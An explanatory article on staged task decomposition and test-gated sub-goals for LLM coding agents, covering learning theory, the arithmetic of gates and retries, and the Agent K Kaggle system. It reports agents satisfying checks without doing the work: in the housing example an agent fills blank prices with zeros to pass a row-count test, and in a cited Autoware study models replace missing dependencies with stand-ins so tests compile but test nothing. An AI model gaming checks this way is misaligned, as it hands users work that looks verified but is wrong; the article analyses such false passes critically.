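# Staged task decomposition and test-gated sub-goals for LLM coding agents

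## Stages, tests and gates, and the ideas about learning behind them

Staged task decomposition is a method of dividing a long programming job for a large language model into ordered stages, each with an automated check. The model may start a stage only after its code has passed the check on the stage before. The model works as an LLM agent, acting in a loop in which it runs code or other tools and reads the results before its next step. The stages and checks are part of the harness, the software that holds the model's prompts, tools and memory and the rules for what happens next. Programmers divided up work and tested the parts long before language models existed, but much of the vocabulary that researchers now use for the method comes from psychologists and teachers.

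### One job in four stages

Suppose a housing office has a file of 10,000 past house sales and wants a program that predicts prices. Prices in the file are variously written as "$310,000", "310000" and "n/a". The program has to read the file, clean it, fit a model (find a formula that predicts the price from the other columns) and write its predictions for a list of new houses to a results file. A decomposition divides a task like this into stages and sets the order in which the agent must do them. Here is one for the housing task.

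| Stage | Sub-goal | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Load the file | The table has 10,000 rows and the expected columns |
| 2. Clean | Turn the prices into numbers | The price column holds only numbers, has no blanks, and at least 9,500 rows remain |
| 3. Fit | Predict the price from the other columns | On sales held back from the fitting, the error is smaller than the error from always guessing the average |
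| 4. Write | Save the predictions | The results file exists and has one row for each new house |

Each check is a unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code and reports whether the code behaves as expected. Each test is also a gate, because the agent may not start the next stage until the test passes.

The agent has passed stage 1 and writes a cleaning function. The harness runs the test, which crashes because Python cannot convert "$310,000" to a number. The harness passes the error message to the agent, which revises the function to strip dollar signs and commas and turn "n/a" into a blank. The conversion now runs, but the test fails because 800 prices are blank. The agent deletes those 800 rows, and the test fails again because only 9,200 rows remain. The agent then restores the rows and fills the blanks with zeros. Every price is now a number and no row is missing, so the test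 passes and the harness opens stage 3.

The test produced a false rejection when it failed the program for deleting the rows. Deleting them was correct, since a sale with no recorded price contains no information about prices. The test then produced a false pass when it accepted the zeros, so the program will now fit its formula to 800 houses with a price of zero. Stage 3 may not catch the mistake either, because some of the held-back sales also have zeros in them. The run can therefore pass all four checks without achieving end-to-end success, which means that the whole task is correct.

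The agent used four attempts at stage 2. Most harnesses set a retry budget, the number of attempts they allow at a stage before abandoning the run or moving on. With a budget of three, this run would have stopped with the better version of the code.

### Four ingredients in one loop

The run above mixes four things that people usually discuss as one.

- Splitting gives the agent four sub-goals in a fixed order in place of one large goal. It needs no tests at all.
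- Checking means that the harness runs a test on the work and records the result. On its own it changes nothing the agent does, though a harness could use the results to pick the best of several attempts.
- Feedback sends the result back to the agent. "Failed" is feedback, and so is a full error message naming the string that broke the conversion, but the second is worth far more.
- Blocking keeps stage 3 shut until stage 2 passes.

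Splitting, feedback and blocking can each help or hurt. Splitting the task reduces what the agent must attend to at once, but it also imposes an order, which may be a bad one. Feedback gives the agent facts about the file that it lacked. Blocking progress until a test passes keeps an early error from spreading into later work, but the run gets stuck whenever the test itself is wrong.

Most published systems change several of these at once. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) describes Agent K, an agent for data-science contests whose early phase has all four. If a system like that beats a plain agent, the result is evidence for the combination but little evidence about any single part. Measuring the effect of one part takes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and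 measures the change. An experimenter could, for instance, keep the four stages and the tests but let the agent continue after a failure. It also helps to give the agent a correct starting state, a codebase in which all earlier stages are known to be right. If the agent starts stage 3 with a properly cleaned file, any failure there comes from the fitting or the stage 3 test, not from the zeros.

### A child's zone and a tutor's scaffold

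Designers often justify staging by pointing to how people learn, but the ideas they borrow do not all support the same part of the design.

The oldest of these ideas is the zone of proximal development, from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose work on it reached a wide Western readership with the 1978 volume *Mind in Society*. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, gives Vygotsky's definition of the zone as the distance between the level at which a child solves problems independently and the higher level the child reaches under adult guidance or with more able peers. Two children with the same solo score can have zones of different sizes, and Vygotsky thought the assisted level more relevant for teaching than the solo one. Ann Brown and her colleagues later turned this into a measuring procedure called "dynamic assessment",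 in which the tester offers a graded series of hints to see how much support the learner needs to finish.

You can easily do something similar with an agent by running it alone on the house-price job, then with stages, then with stages and error messages, and noting where it first succeeds. Grosnit and colleagues similarly define an "Agent's ZPD" as the tasks an agent fails alone but completes with support.

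The idea of scaffolding comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which used the word for the support a tutor gives a young child building a wooden pyramid puzzle. This support lets the child finish something "beyond his unassisted efforts". In this sense a scaffold, unlike a harness, is outside support for a learner or agent. The paper did not connect scaffolding to Vygotsky. *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, by the education writer Hendrick, traces how teachers and psychologists fused the two ideas after 1978, when scaffolding began to look like the practical form of Vygotsky's abstract zone of proximal development.

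Rogoff (1990), in *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)*, lists six jobs for the tutor. The tutor wins the child's interest, simplifies the task into parts the child can manage, keeps the child focused on the goal, marks where the child's work differs from the ideal solution, controls frustration, and demonstrates an idealized version of the solution. Simplifying the task is close to splitting it, and marking the differences covers checking and feedback. Interest and frustration have no obvious counterpart in software. Blocking is not on the list, so the scaffolding literature is the wrong source to cite in defense of a gate.

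The evidence for scaffolding is also weaker than its fame suggests. In 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested the rule that a tutor should take more control after a child fails and less after a child succeeds. With 32 children, eight to a group, they found that this rule had a very large advantage over three less responsive styles of teaching. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and published their plan in advance. The tutors followed their instructions about as accurately as the original ones had (68.9% of the time against 70%), but the children taught responsively did no better than the others when they later worked alone. According to Hendrick, the other three groups closely resembled their 1978 counterparts, but the eight children in the original responsive group had made far more attempts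 than anyone in the repeat.

In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit describes scaffolding as a matter of timing, dosing and fine-tuning, which the simple rule left out, and does not conclude that it never works. The failed replication concerns one rule and one puzzle with very young children, so it is not evidence that an agent gains nothing from extra guidance after a failed test. But a designer who builds such a rule into a harness has to test it on agents, because the famous result with children is not enough to justify it.

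### The classroom gate

Mastery learning is a much closer precedent for blocking. In *Good-bye, Teacher* (1968), the psychologist Keller described an introductory psychology course at Arizona State University with 30 units in a fixed order. Students had to show mastery of each unit, usually by passing a "readiness" test, before moving on. The test had ten fill-in questions and a short essay question. A proctor, an undergraduate who had done well in the course, marked it on the spot and asked the student to explain any wrong answers. A student who could not defend them had to study for at least another half hour before trying again, but failed attempts did not count against the grade. Keller's imaginary average student needed nearly two tests per unit.

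All four ingredients are there, with the proctor supplying the feedback and the end of term acting as the retry budget. An objection that people now raise against staged agents is there too. A critic wrote to Keller with "grave apprehension" about breaking a subject into "little packages", which the critic thought would leave all but the strongest minds without a view of the whole field. Keller's answer was that the units were bigger than the critic supposed, each closer to understanding a principle than to filling in a word. That seems to me the right thing to argue about

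 for agents as well: how large a stage is, and how much of the rest of the job the agent can see from inside it. An agent that cleans the house-price file without any view of stage 3 has little reason to notice that a price of zero will ruin the fit. Keller's course also ended with a final examination on the whole term's work, the counterpart of an end-to-end test.

The argument for gating is strongest where later work depends on earlier work. Slavin (1987), in *Mastery Learning Reconsidered*, gives the standard example, a child who never learned to subtract and so is sure to fail at long division. Slavin then reviewed studies of whole-class mastery teaching in elementary and secondary schools that ran for at least four weeks. On standardized tests there was essentially no evidence of a benefit. On tests that the experimenters had written themselves the gains were moderate, with little sign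 that they lasted. (Keller's self-paced version, mostly a college method, fell outside the review.)

Slavin gave two reasons why earlier reviews had reported much better results for mastery learning, and both apply almost unchanged to agents. The first is extra time. In an experiment by Arlin and Webster, pupils under mastery rules scored about twice as high on daily tests as the others but spent more than twice as long on the material. Four days later they still remembered more in total, but less per hour of teaching. A gated agent that retries a stage five times also uses more computation than an agent that gets one attempt, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget. The second reason is the choice of test. Experimenters' own tests tend to match what the mastery class practised and leave out whatever else the control class covered. Similarly, an agent that revises its code until it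 passes the gates will do well on them, so judging it takes separate tests that it has never seen.

### What changes when the agent succeeds

Curriculum learning, which Bengio and colleagues introduced to a wide machine-learning audience in 2009, means training a model on examples or tasks ordered from easy to hard. Staging also follows an order, and some curricula also hold back harder material until the model performs well on easier material. But unlike staging, curriculum learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and those changes remain after the curriculum ends.

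*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) applied the classroom idea to training. It used small grid worlds with scripted partners, modelled on experiments in child psychology, and took from Jerome Bruner the idea of a caretaker who gradually helps less and demands more. One case study examined how a scaffolded environment affects agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. Because those agents were still in training, the study is part of the history of training curricula and has little bearing on how to guide a finished language model through a coding task.

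The wider record of curricula is mixed. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, count curricula among the widely used teaching techniques in machine learning but question how useful they are for embodied agents (ones that act in a physical or simulated world), given some negative results. Language model developers mostly shuffle their training text rather than sort it by difficulty.

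Even training with support can leave a model dependent on it. Hillier and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues in which agents learned to follow an expert. Agents that only copied the expert did well while it was there but failed once it was gone. Agents kept the skill when the researchers gave them a memory and a bias towards attending to the expert, varied the terrain, and made the expert drop out during training.

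Education researchers call that last step fading, the gradual withdrawal of help as the learner improves. Pea treats it as essential to scaffolding, and separates "scaffolds-with-fading" from "scaffolds-for-performance", supports such as stairs that have to stay in place for the performance to continue. Pea also asks for independent evidence that the learner cannot do the task unaided, and worries about pupils who produce the right forms only because the software forces them to, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its owner's cues.

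By this standard, most staged harnesses are scaffolds for performance. Training on a curriculum changes the model's weights, while a staged task usually changes only what the agent sees and may do. The weights are the same after the house-price run as before it, so if the same agent gets a similar file the next day without stages or tests, it is as likely to succeed as if the first run had never happened. A higher success rate with support means that the support helped, but it need not mean that the agent learned anything.

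Relying on permanent support is fine for many purposes. Pea asks "Why fade?" about any tool that people can count on having, and the housing office only needs its predictions. The reliance matters when someone uses the supported score to measure what the model can do on its own, or runs the agent somewhere without the tests.

Some systems fall in between because they keep notes. Agent K's weights do not change either, but after the staged phase it writes summaries of its successful solutions and rereads them when it faces open-ended problems without the stages. An experiment could test whether this amounts to learning by removing the stages and comparing the agent's performance with and without its notes.

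## The arithmetic of stages, checks and retries

Staging requires someone to write the checks and uses extra computation when the agent retries. A simple probability calculation shows when this is worthwhile. The calculation makes strong assumptions, several of which don't hold for real agents, but it shows which quantities matter most.

### Six stages in a row

Suppose a task has n stages, the agent gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, and no mistake is repaired later. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 80% of the time at each of six stages finishes the task correctly only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

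Now put a gate after every stage, with a check that never errs, and allow K independent tries. The agent gets stuck at a stage only if all K tries fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The task therefore succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − p)ᴷ]ⁿ

With three tries, each stage succeeds 99.2% of the time and the task 95% of the time.

A simpler design has one perfect check on the finished program and lets the agent attempt the whole job up to three times. That succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴷ, or about 0.60. After an error in stage 5, the agent repeats only that stage if every stage is gated, but all six if the only check is at the end.

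A fair comparison has to count the extra work, as with Slavin's mastery classes. A run without checks makes six stage attempts. With perfect gates, the average number of tries at a stage is [1 − (1 − p)ᴷ]/p, or 1.24, and a run averages about 7.3 stage attempts. The final-check design averages 13.7. To match the gates' 95% success rate, it would have to allow ten whole attempts and would average about 22 stage attempts. Under these assumptions, gated runs succeed more often than runs with only a final check and use fewer stage attempts.

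The gain depends on p. When p is 0.2, the same gates raise success from almost nothing to only about 1%, and when p is close to 1, there is little left to gain. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer feeds into the next. In a single call per chain, the model got every answer right in 64 of 70 chains, which corresponds to a p of about 0.994. A harness that posed one problem at a time and had the model verify each answer got all 70 chains right, using about two and a half times as much input text. Because the harness changed both the splitting and the checking, the result does not show which of them produced the improvement.

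### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks err in both directions. Let a be the chance that a check passes wrong work, and b the chance that it rejects right work. An attempt can get through the gate by being right and passing, with probability p(1 − b), or by being wrong and passing anyway, with probability (1 − p)a. The chance that the gate accepts an attempt is the sum:

A = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

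The share of accepted work that is actually right is

c = p(1 − b)/A

The gate accepts something within K tries with probability 1 − (1 − A)ᴷ, so the stage succeeds with probability

c[1 − (1 − A)ᴷ]

and the task with that number raised to the power n. Zhao and colleagues derive the same quantities for a chain of dependent steps. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, arrives at the identical stage formula from a different problem, in which a system generates many candidate answers and submits a random one from those that a verifier accepts.

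If a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, with p = 0.8 as before, then A is 0.82, c is about 0.93, and a stage succeeds about 92% of the time with three tries. All six stages succeed about 61% of the time.

| Design (p = 0.8, six stages) | Task succeeds | Average stage attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.26 | 6 |
| Perfect check at the end, three whole attempts | 0.60 | 13.7 |
| Perfect gates, three tries per stage | 0.95 | 7.3 |
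| Faulty gates (a = 0.3, b = 0.05), three tries per stage | 0.61 | 7.2 |
| The same faulty gates, one try per stage | 0.19 | 3.9 |

The faulty gates do about as well as a perfect final check, with roughly half the work. They still lose most of what perfect gates would have gained, almost entirely because of false passes. The task succeeds 64% of the time with false passes alone (a = 0.3, b = 0) and 92% of the time with false rejections alone (a = 0, b = 0.05).

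The two error rates in that comparison are unequal, but the errors also respond differently to a larger retry budget. If the check rejects 30% of correct work and never passes wrong work, the success rate is 0.59 with three tries and 0.96 with six. If it passes 30% of wrong work and never rejects correct work, going from three tries to six raises the success rate only from 0.64 to 0.65. Retries make up for false rejections because the agent can submit correct work again, but they can't make up for false passes because the run has already moved on. A stage's success rate cannot exceed c, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling, however many tries the harness allows.

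This reasoning assumes that false rejections are random, so a retry may pass. But only wrong work could pass the row minimum in the house-price test. With a check like that, each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

The formula also assumes that the harness abandons the run when the tries run out. If it keeps the last attempt and moves on, a check with b = 0.3 and a = 0 yields 0.79 with three tries instead of 0.59, because much of the rejected work was fine. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the choice makes little difference (0.62 against 0.61). These numbers leave out one advantage of abandoning the run, which is that its owner learns something went wrong.

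A gate helps only if it passes right work more often than wrong work and the agent can try again after a rejection. The first condition, a < 1 − b, is equivalent to accepted work being right more often than unchecked work (c > p). With one try, a gate can reject right work but can't add any, which is why the last row of the table is below the first. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from open-source projects. When an agent had one attempt per issue, discarding the patches that a language-model verifier rejected lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

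A false-pass rate of 0.3 is realistic for some tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Iyengar used a stricter test suite to measure how often the original tests passed wrong programs. The rate ran from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models it rose almost in step with ability, probably because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are subtler. These models are old, but the trend means that a model upgrade can raise both p and a, so the gates need measuring again after every upgrade.

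A second check helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first, which often happens. If the two checks' mistakes were independent and work had to pass both, the 0.61 in the table would become 0.78. In Iyengar's data, though, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, and taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one left the success rate about the same. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra calls raised it by up to 4.8 percentage points.

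### How far apart to put the gates

Keller's critic worried about "little packages", and the same arithmetic gives part of an answer on how large a stage should be. Zhao and colleagues consider an agent that takes n steps and errs at each with probability e. A perfect check runs after every k steps and sends the agent back to the start of the segment if it finds a mistake. If a check costs v times as much as a step, the expected cost of the whole job is

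(n/k)(k + v)/(1 − e)ᵏ

With short segments the agent does too much checking, and with long ones it does too much rework, because one mistake forces it to redo the whole segment. When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best segment length k is roughly the square root of v/e, where v is the work of one check, measured in steps, and e is the chance of an error at each step.

They tested the full version of this rule on GPT-6 Astra with 16-step chains of arithmetic. The model erred on about 4.9% of steps, and a check took the equivalent of 0.874 of a step. The rule, fixed in advance, set a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, that policy failed once and took the equivalent of 25.2 steps per chain, exactly as forecast. However, the segment check was a short program that computed the right answer, and few coding tasks have such a program.

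The formula favors small stages when the checks are unit tests, because running a test takes very little compute compared with a model's attempt at the stage. It leaves out the effort of writing a good test. The number of gates worth having therefore depends less on compute than on how many places in the job have a check with a low false-pass rate.

### Tries that repeat the same mistake

The 95% figure for perfect gates assumes that each retry is independent and has the same chance of success as the first try. In practice, that chance depends on what the agent has learned between tries. Suppose the first try at a stage succeeds 80% of the time, as before. If a useful error message raises the success rate of the next two tries to 90%, the chance of completing all six stages with perfect gates is 99%. If the agent mostly repeats its mistake and those tries succeed only 30% of the time, the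 chance falls to 54%.

Because a retry with the same prompt, evidence and files uses no new information about the failure, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a harness allow another try when an outside observation has added to the evidence, not merely because the last try failed. In the house-price run, the crash on "$310,000" was such an observation.

Retries could also be worse than first attempts. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent whose failed attempt stays in its context, the text it reads before acting, and misleads the next one. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with a lower probability p₁, the chance of success within K attempts is

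p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

The evidence comes from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Three independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. Yang's formula gives 81.2% when p₁ is 0.113, but only because Yang chose p₁ to match that one number. The same paper reports two other agents that restarted from scratch each time, so that no failed attempt could mislead the next. One of them, USEagent, went from 33.2% in one attempt to 49.5% in five, where independence predicts 86.7%. Since restarts fell short even without clutter from failed attempts, the Verdent figure is weak evidence that clutter caused its shortfall.

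A simpler explanation for both cases is that some tasks are beyond the agent, however many attempts it gets. Iyengar measured this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solves an average problem in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten independent tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Even across 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 issues remained unresolved.

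Suppose the 80% success rate is an average, and the agent can never complete 15% of stages but gets the others right 94% of the time. Without gates, the six-stage task still succeeds 26% of the time. With perfect gates and three tries per stage, it succeeds 38% of the time, instead of the 95% expected if every try at every stage had an 80% chance. No retry budget does better. Forecasting the effect of gates therefore requires data from repeated tries at the same stages, not just an average success rate.

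Retries can also raise the false-pass rate, because the agent revises its work to satisfy the check. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes language models writing small programs to test Autoware, a self-driving software project. When a program failed to compile, the model received the error messages and tried to repair it. This got every program from one model to compile, but only 652 of the 2,960 programs across all conditions could be linked to the rest of the software and run. When a dependency was missing, the models often deleted it and wrote a stand-in, so the program compiled but no longer tested Autoware.

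### Stages that succeed and fail together

Sometimes pⁿ is accurate. In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic chains, the per-step error rate was 4.9%, so pⁿ predicted that 44.8% of 16-step chains would be correct, and 51 of 100 were. But those steps are all alike, unlike programming stages.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) is a more varied test, in which 19 models ran workflows of up to 20 interdependent subtasks. The agents worked through APIs, the interfaces by which programs request data and actions from other programs, so this was not programming in the usual sense. Multiplying the success rates on separate subtasks predicted that the models would complete 41.4% of the 20-subtask workflows, but they completed 74.4%. The paper gives two reasons. First, the grading of a long workflow covered only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work relied on, so an agent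 could skip some intermediate requirements without penalty. Second, success was correlated, since a model that handled the early part of a workflow tended to handle the rest. When failures are concentrated in a few runs, more runs have no failures, and pⁿ underestimates the success rate.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would need. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of stages. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) had found a ratio between a quarter and a sixth. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task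 hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that success rates across many tasks cannot show whether it does. If each task had its own constant failure rate, successes on long tasks would come mostly from tasks with low rates, so the combined curve would look as if the rate were falling.

A single formula may not cover all this. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks.

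### Correct parts that do not fit

Every formula so far assumes that the task succeeds if each stage does. In the housing job, that assumption would fail if the cleaning stage converted prices to thousands of dollars and the writing stage expected dollars. Each stage would pass a reasonable check of its own, but every prediction in the results file would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) tested models on loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program's loop repeats. Proving a program correct usually requires an invariant that meets three conditions at once. The researchers asked models to meet each condition separately and then combine the answers. Mistral met all three separately on 16 problems but produced a working combination on only 9. The models were weak by current standards, so the size of this drop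 may not carry over to newer ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, treats the pattern as general and reports that agents that get most tool calls right frequently fail the whole task.

Even when every part is correct, the parts may not work together. If they do so with probability g, perfect gates give an overall success probability of 0.95 × g. Retries within stages do not change g, so raising it requires a check on the assembled program, such as an end-to-end test at the last gate, or a search for versions of the parts that work together.

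### Comparing the whole with its parts

These complications pull in different directions, so a low success rate on a long task does not reveal what went wrong. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to narrow it down. They start each stage from a prepared checkpoint in which the earlier stages are complete, and measure the probability qᵢ that the agent passes stage i. Multiplying these gives the product baseline, the success rate to expect if stages behave in a full run as they do separately:

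expected success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

They then run the whole task without resets and take the natural logarithm of the ratio of expected to observed success, which they call the horizon residual.

In their example, a coding agent must make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from a clean checkpoint. The baseline for completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the agent completes them 41% of the time, the residual is zero and ordinary compounding explains the failures. If it completes them only 10% of the time, about a quarter as often as the baseline, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41. Compounding alone doesn't explain why the agent does so much worse when it makes the repairs in sequence. Its earlier edits may have damaged the code, a long transcript may have distracted it, or it may have lost track of the goal.

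A negative residual means the full run did better than predicted, perhaps because the agent used feedback or recovered from mistakes that the baseline counts as final. The 20-subtask workflows of Wan and colleagues have a residual of about −0.59, though part of that is because the long runs were graded more leniently.

If the residual is near zero, most failures are separate mistakes at individual stages, and retries behind a good check should help. A large positive residual suggests that something is passing from stage to stage, such as wrong code or a cluttered context. A gate can stop the wrong code but does nothing about the context. False passes can also produce a positive residual. The zeros in the housing job would do this, because they spoil stage 3 only in the full run.

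One can also split the residual by stage, comparing the agent's success rate at each stage when it starts from a checkpoint with its success rate in full runs that reach that stage. If the third repair accounts for most of the 1.41, the first experiment should target it, although the damage that surfaces there may date from the first repair.

Peng and colleagues caution that the residual proves little because it depends on how someone divided the task and what the checkpoints contained. A checkpoint can reveal information the agent would otherwise have had to find, such as which file needs changing. Two reasonable protocols could give residuals of opposite sign, in which case Peng and colleagues would draw no conclusion. Simple multiplication also fails for agents that can retry or recover across stages, which need a simulation instead. Test errors are another problem. Peng and colleagues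 cite an audit in which tests inherited from old code changes disagreed with a judge on 32.4% of runs, compared with 1.4% for purpose-written tests.

Estimating the residual also takes many runs. By their approximate formula, 20 trials of each repair and 20 full runs would give the 1.41 estimate a standard error of about 0.7, barely small enough to distinguish it from zero. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.3.

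As of July 2026, Peng and colleagues had found no published evaluation that carried out the whole procedure. Several benchmarks have measured large gaps between stages run separately and stages run in one continuous codebase, but they did not multiply the rates from the separate runs to predict the rate for the whole task.

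## Data-science agents that pass hand-written tests stage by stage

Two systems from 2024, Agent K and AutoKaggle, work much like the housing example, with tests that people wrote in advance. Both compete on Kaggle, a website where a host publishes a dataset, entrants predict values the host keeps hidden, and a leaderboard ranks the predictions. Kaggle suits such agents because most competitions need the same steps in the same order, so one set of tests can serve many of them. It also scores every entry outside the harness.

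### How Agent K prepares a competition

Grosnit and colleagues built Agent K on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. Given a competition's web address, the agent downloads the files, summarizes the competition's pages, decides whether the data are tables, images, text or a mixture, and writes a plan. It then fills a workspace with files in a standard format. The most important are "maps", tables that list each example's id with its features, the path to its image, or its correct answer. In the remaining stages, the agent writes code that turns the answers into numbers a model can learn from, code that puts predictions into the form the competition accepts, and a scoring function that reproduces the competition's metric.

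The hand-written tests check the format of the workspace, so the same ones work for competitions about leaves, film reviews and bike rentals. For example, the test for a map of training images loads the file and requires an "id" column, at least one row, and another column of image paths. It raises an error if any path points to a missing file. When a test fails, the harness saves the error message and adds it to the prompt for the agent's next try at the stage. If the agent runs out of tries, the run ends.

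The first few stages have no tests, including the one where the agent decides what kinds of data it has. That decision determines which later stages it skips. If the agent overlooked the images in a competition's data, it would skip the image stages and their tests.

Some tests, which Grosnit and colleagues call meta-unit tests, cover several stages at once. After the agent has made all its training maps, one of these tests joins them by id and loads a small batch of examples. Without it, each map could pass its own test while using different ids, much as one housing stage used dollars and the other used thousands of dollars. If a meta-unit test fails, the agent returns to the earliest stage that the test covers. The model writes an explanation of what may have gone wrong, then revisits the stages in order, rereading its code for each and either rewriting it or leaving it alone. The last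 test of the workspace phase runs a light version of the modelling work that comes next, to check whether everything fits together.

### What the agent does with an error message

Grosnit and colleagues reproduce one failed attempt in full. The competition task was to classify the type of landscape in a photograph, and the agent had to map each training image to its path. Its script ran without crashing and printed a message that it had saved the file, but the stage's test failed because it could not find "glacier/59804579.jpg". The competition's table lists each path relative to a folder named "train", and the script had copied the paths without adding the folder.

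The agent's next prompt contained the old script, its output, the test's complete error message, and a solved case that the harness had retrieved from Agent K's memory of other competitions. In that case, the script had put "train" into the path twice, and the fix was to keep only the file name. Copying that fix here would have removed the "glacier" folder from the path and failed again. The images are in the "train" folder, so the model instead put that folder's full location in front of each path.

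The test caught a mistake that crash messages alone would have missed. Knowing which file was missing also made the repair easy. But the example combines feedback from the test with a lesson from another competition, and we can't tell from one successful repair how much each contributed.

### From the workspace to a set of predictions

Once the workspace passes its tests, a second set of stages produces predictions. If the data are only tables, the agent prepares them for an in-house program that automatically tries and combines standard models. If the data include images or text, the agent prepares any images, chooses a pretrained model that turns each image or text into a list of numbers, and writes a final layer that turns those numbers into predictions.

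These parts have checks too. In a dogs-versus-cats image classification competition, the code template passes the training images through the agent's preparation step and raises an error if they come out in different shapes. The error message includes a suggested line of code to fix the problem. Another check confirms that the agent's model has a working function for unlocking its last layers so that training can adjust them.

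Humans designed much of what follows. The harness searches for good training settings in up to 20 trials, trains the model on five different splits of the data, averages the predictions, and blends solutions once the agent has at least three. The agent writes none of this code. The staged phase therefore provides a good deal of expert practice along with its tests, so either could explain a strong result.

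### What the 92.5% counts

Agent K successfully set up 92.5% of competitions overall. Its weakest stage was creating the map of training images, at 77.8%, which Grosnit and colleagues attribute to the complicated folders in image competitions. The overall rate can be higher because many competitions have no images.

A setup counts as successful when it passes the tests, so 92.5% is the agent's pass rate, and the share of correct workspaces could be lower. The figure may also be out of date, because the first version of the paper gives the same 92.5% but reports leaderboard results for 65 competitions, while the benchmark in the revised version has 81. Those 65 were competitions that the agent had managed to set up and enter at least once, so the leaderboard results leave out those where it never passed the setup tests.

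Grosnit and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can pass every test and still set up a competition incorrectly. They don't give an example, but it is easy to construct one from their list of checks. One competition in the benchmark asks for the species of a leaf. Suppose a script shifts the column of image paths down by one row, so that each leaf gets its neighbour's photograph. Every path would still lead to a real image and every id would still match the other maps, so the listed checks would all pass, but the model would learn from the wrong pictures. Similarly, a scoring function could run without errors but compute the wrong number, which would lead the agent to prefer the wrong solutions.

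Such gaps are difficult to close with general tests. A test that checks whether each photograph is matched to the right leaf would work for only one competition, and Grosnit and colleagues wanted tests that work for all of them. They suggest that a future version of the agent could write extra tests for each competition.

### Agent K against agents without stages

After the staged phase, Agent K gets equal time to work without stages. Starting from summaries of its staged solutions, it drafts, debugs and improves complete scripts. Each phase lasts up to one day for tabular data and two days for images or text.

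Grosnit and colleagues compared this full system with a version that has only the staged phase, and with three agents that work without stages from the start. These three follow the ReAct pattern, in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as running code. Their software comes from AIDE, an agent that drafts a whole solution as one script and keeps revising it. One used the same Qwen model as Agent K, and another used DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The third used Qwen with notebooks and technical write-ups from 24 other competitions, to test whether any expert advice might work as well as Agent K's stages. All three had as much time as Agent K's two phases together.

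The measure was the leaderboard quantile, roughly the percentage of human entrants that an agent matched or beat. This is a better test than the setup rate because Agent K's own checks don't determine the score. The comparison still favors the agent somewhat, since it can use pretrained models that did not exist when some of the competitions ran. When Grosnit and colleagues excluded those models, Agent K still had 19 medal-level results. Medal-level results also mean more in competitions that award real medals, because these tend to attract stronger entrants. Agent K reached gold level in four of those competitions and silver level in four more.

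The comparison provides limited evidence about gates. It covers 69 competitions and counts only those in which each method made at least one valid submission. This excludes runs that never produced a usable file, even though helping runs finish is the most obvious benefit a gate might have. The agents also differ in much more than their gates, since Agent K has an automatic search for training settings and a blending tool.

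### Paying for the staged phase

In a narrower experiment, Grosnit and colleagues compared Agent K with and without the summaries it carries over from its staged phase. After equal time in the open-ended phase, the agent with summaries reached higher leaderboard quantiles (p = 1.67 × 10⁻⁴).

But the agent with summaries had already spent time in the staged phase to produce them. Once Grosnit and colleagues counted that time, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26). If the summaries made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about a quarter of the time. The summaries may still help, but an agent without stages may do about as well if it gets the extra hours. Slavin found the same problem in studies of mastery learning.

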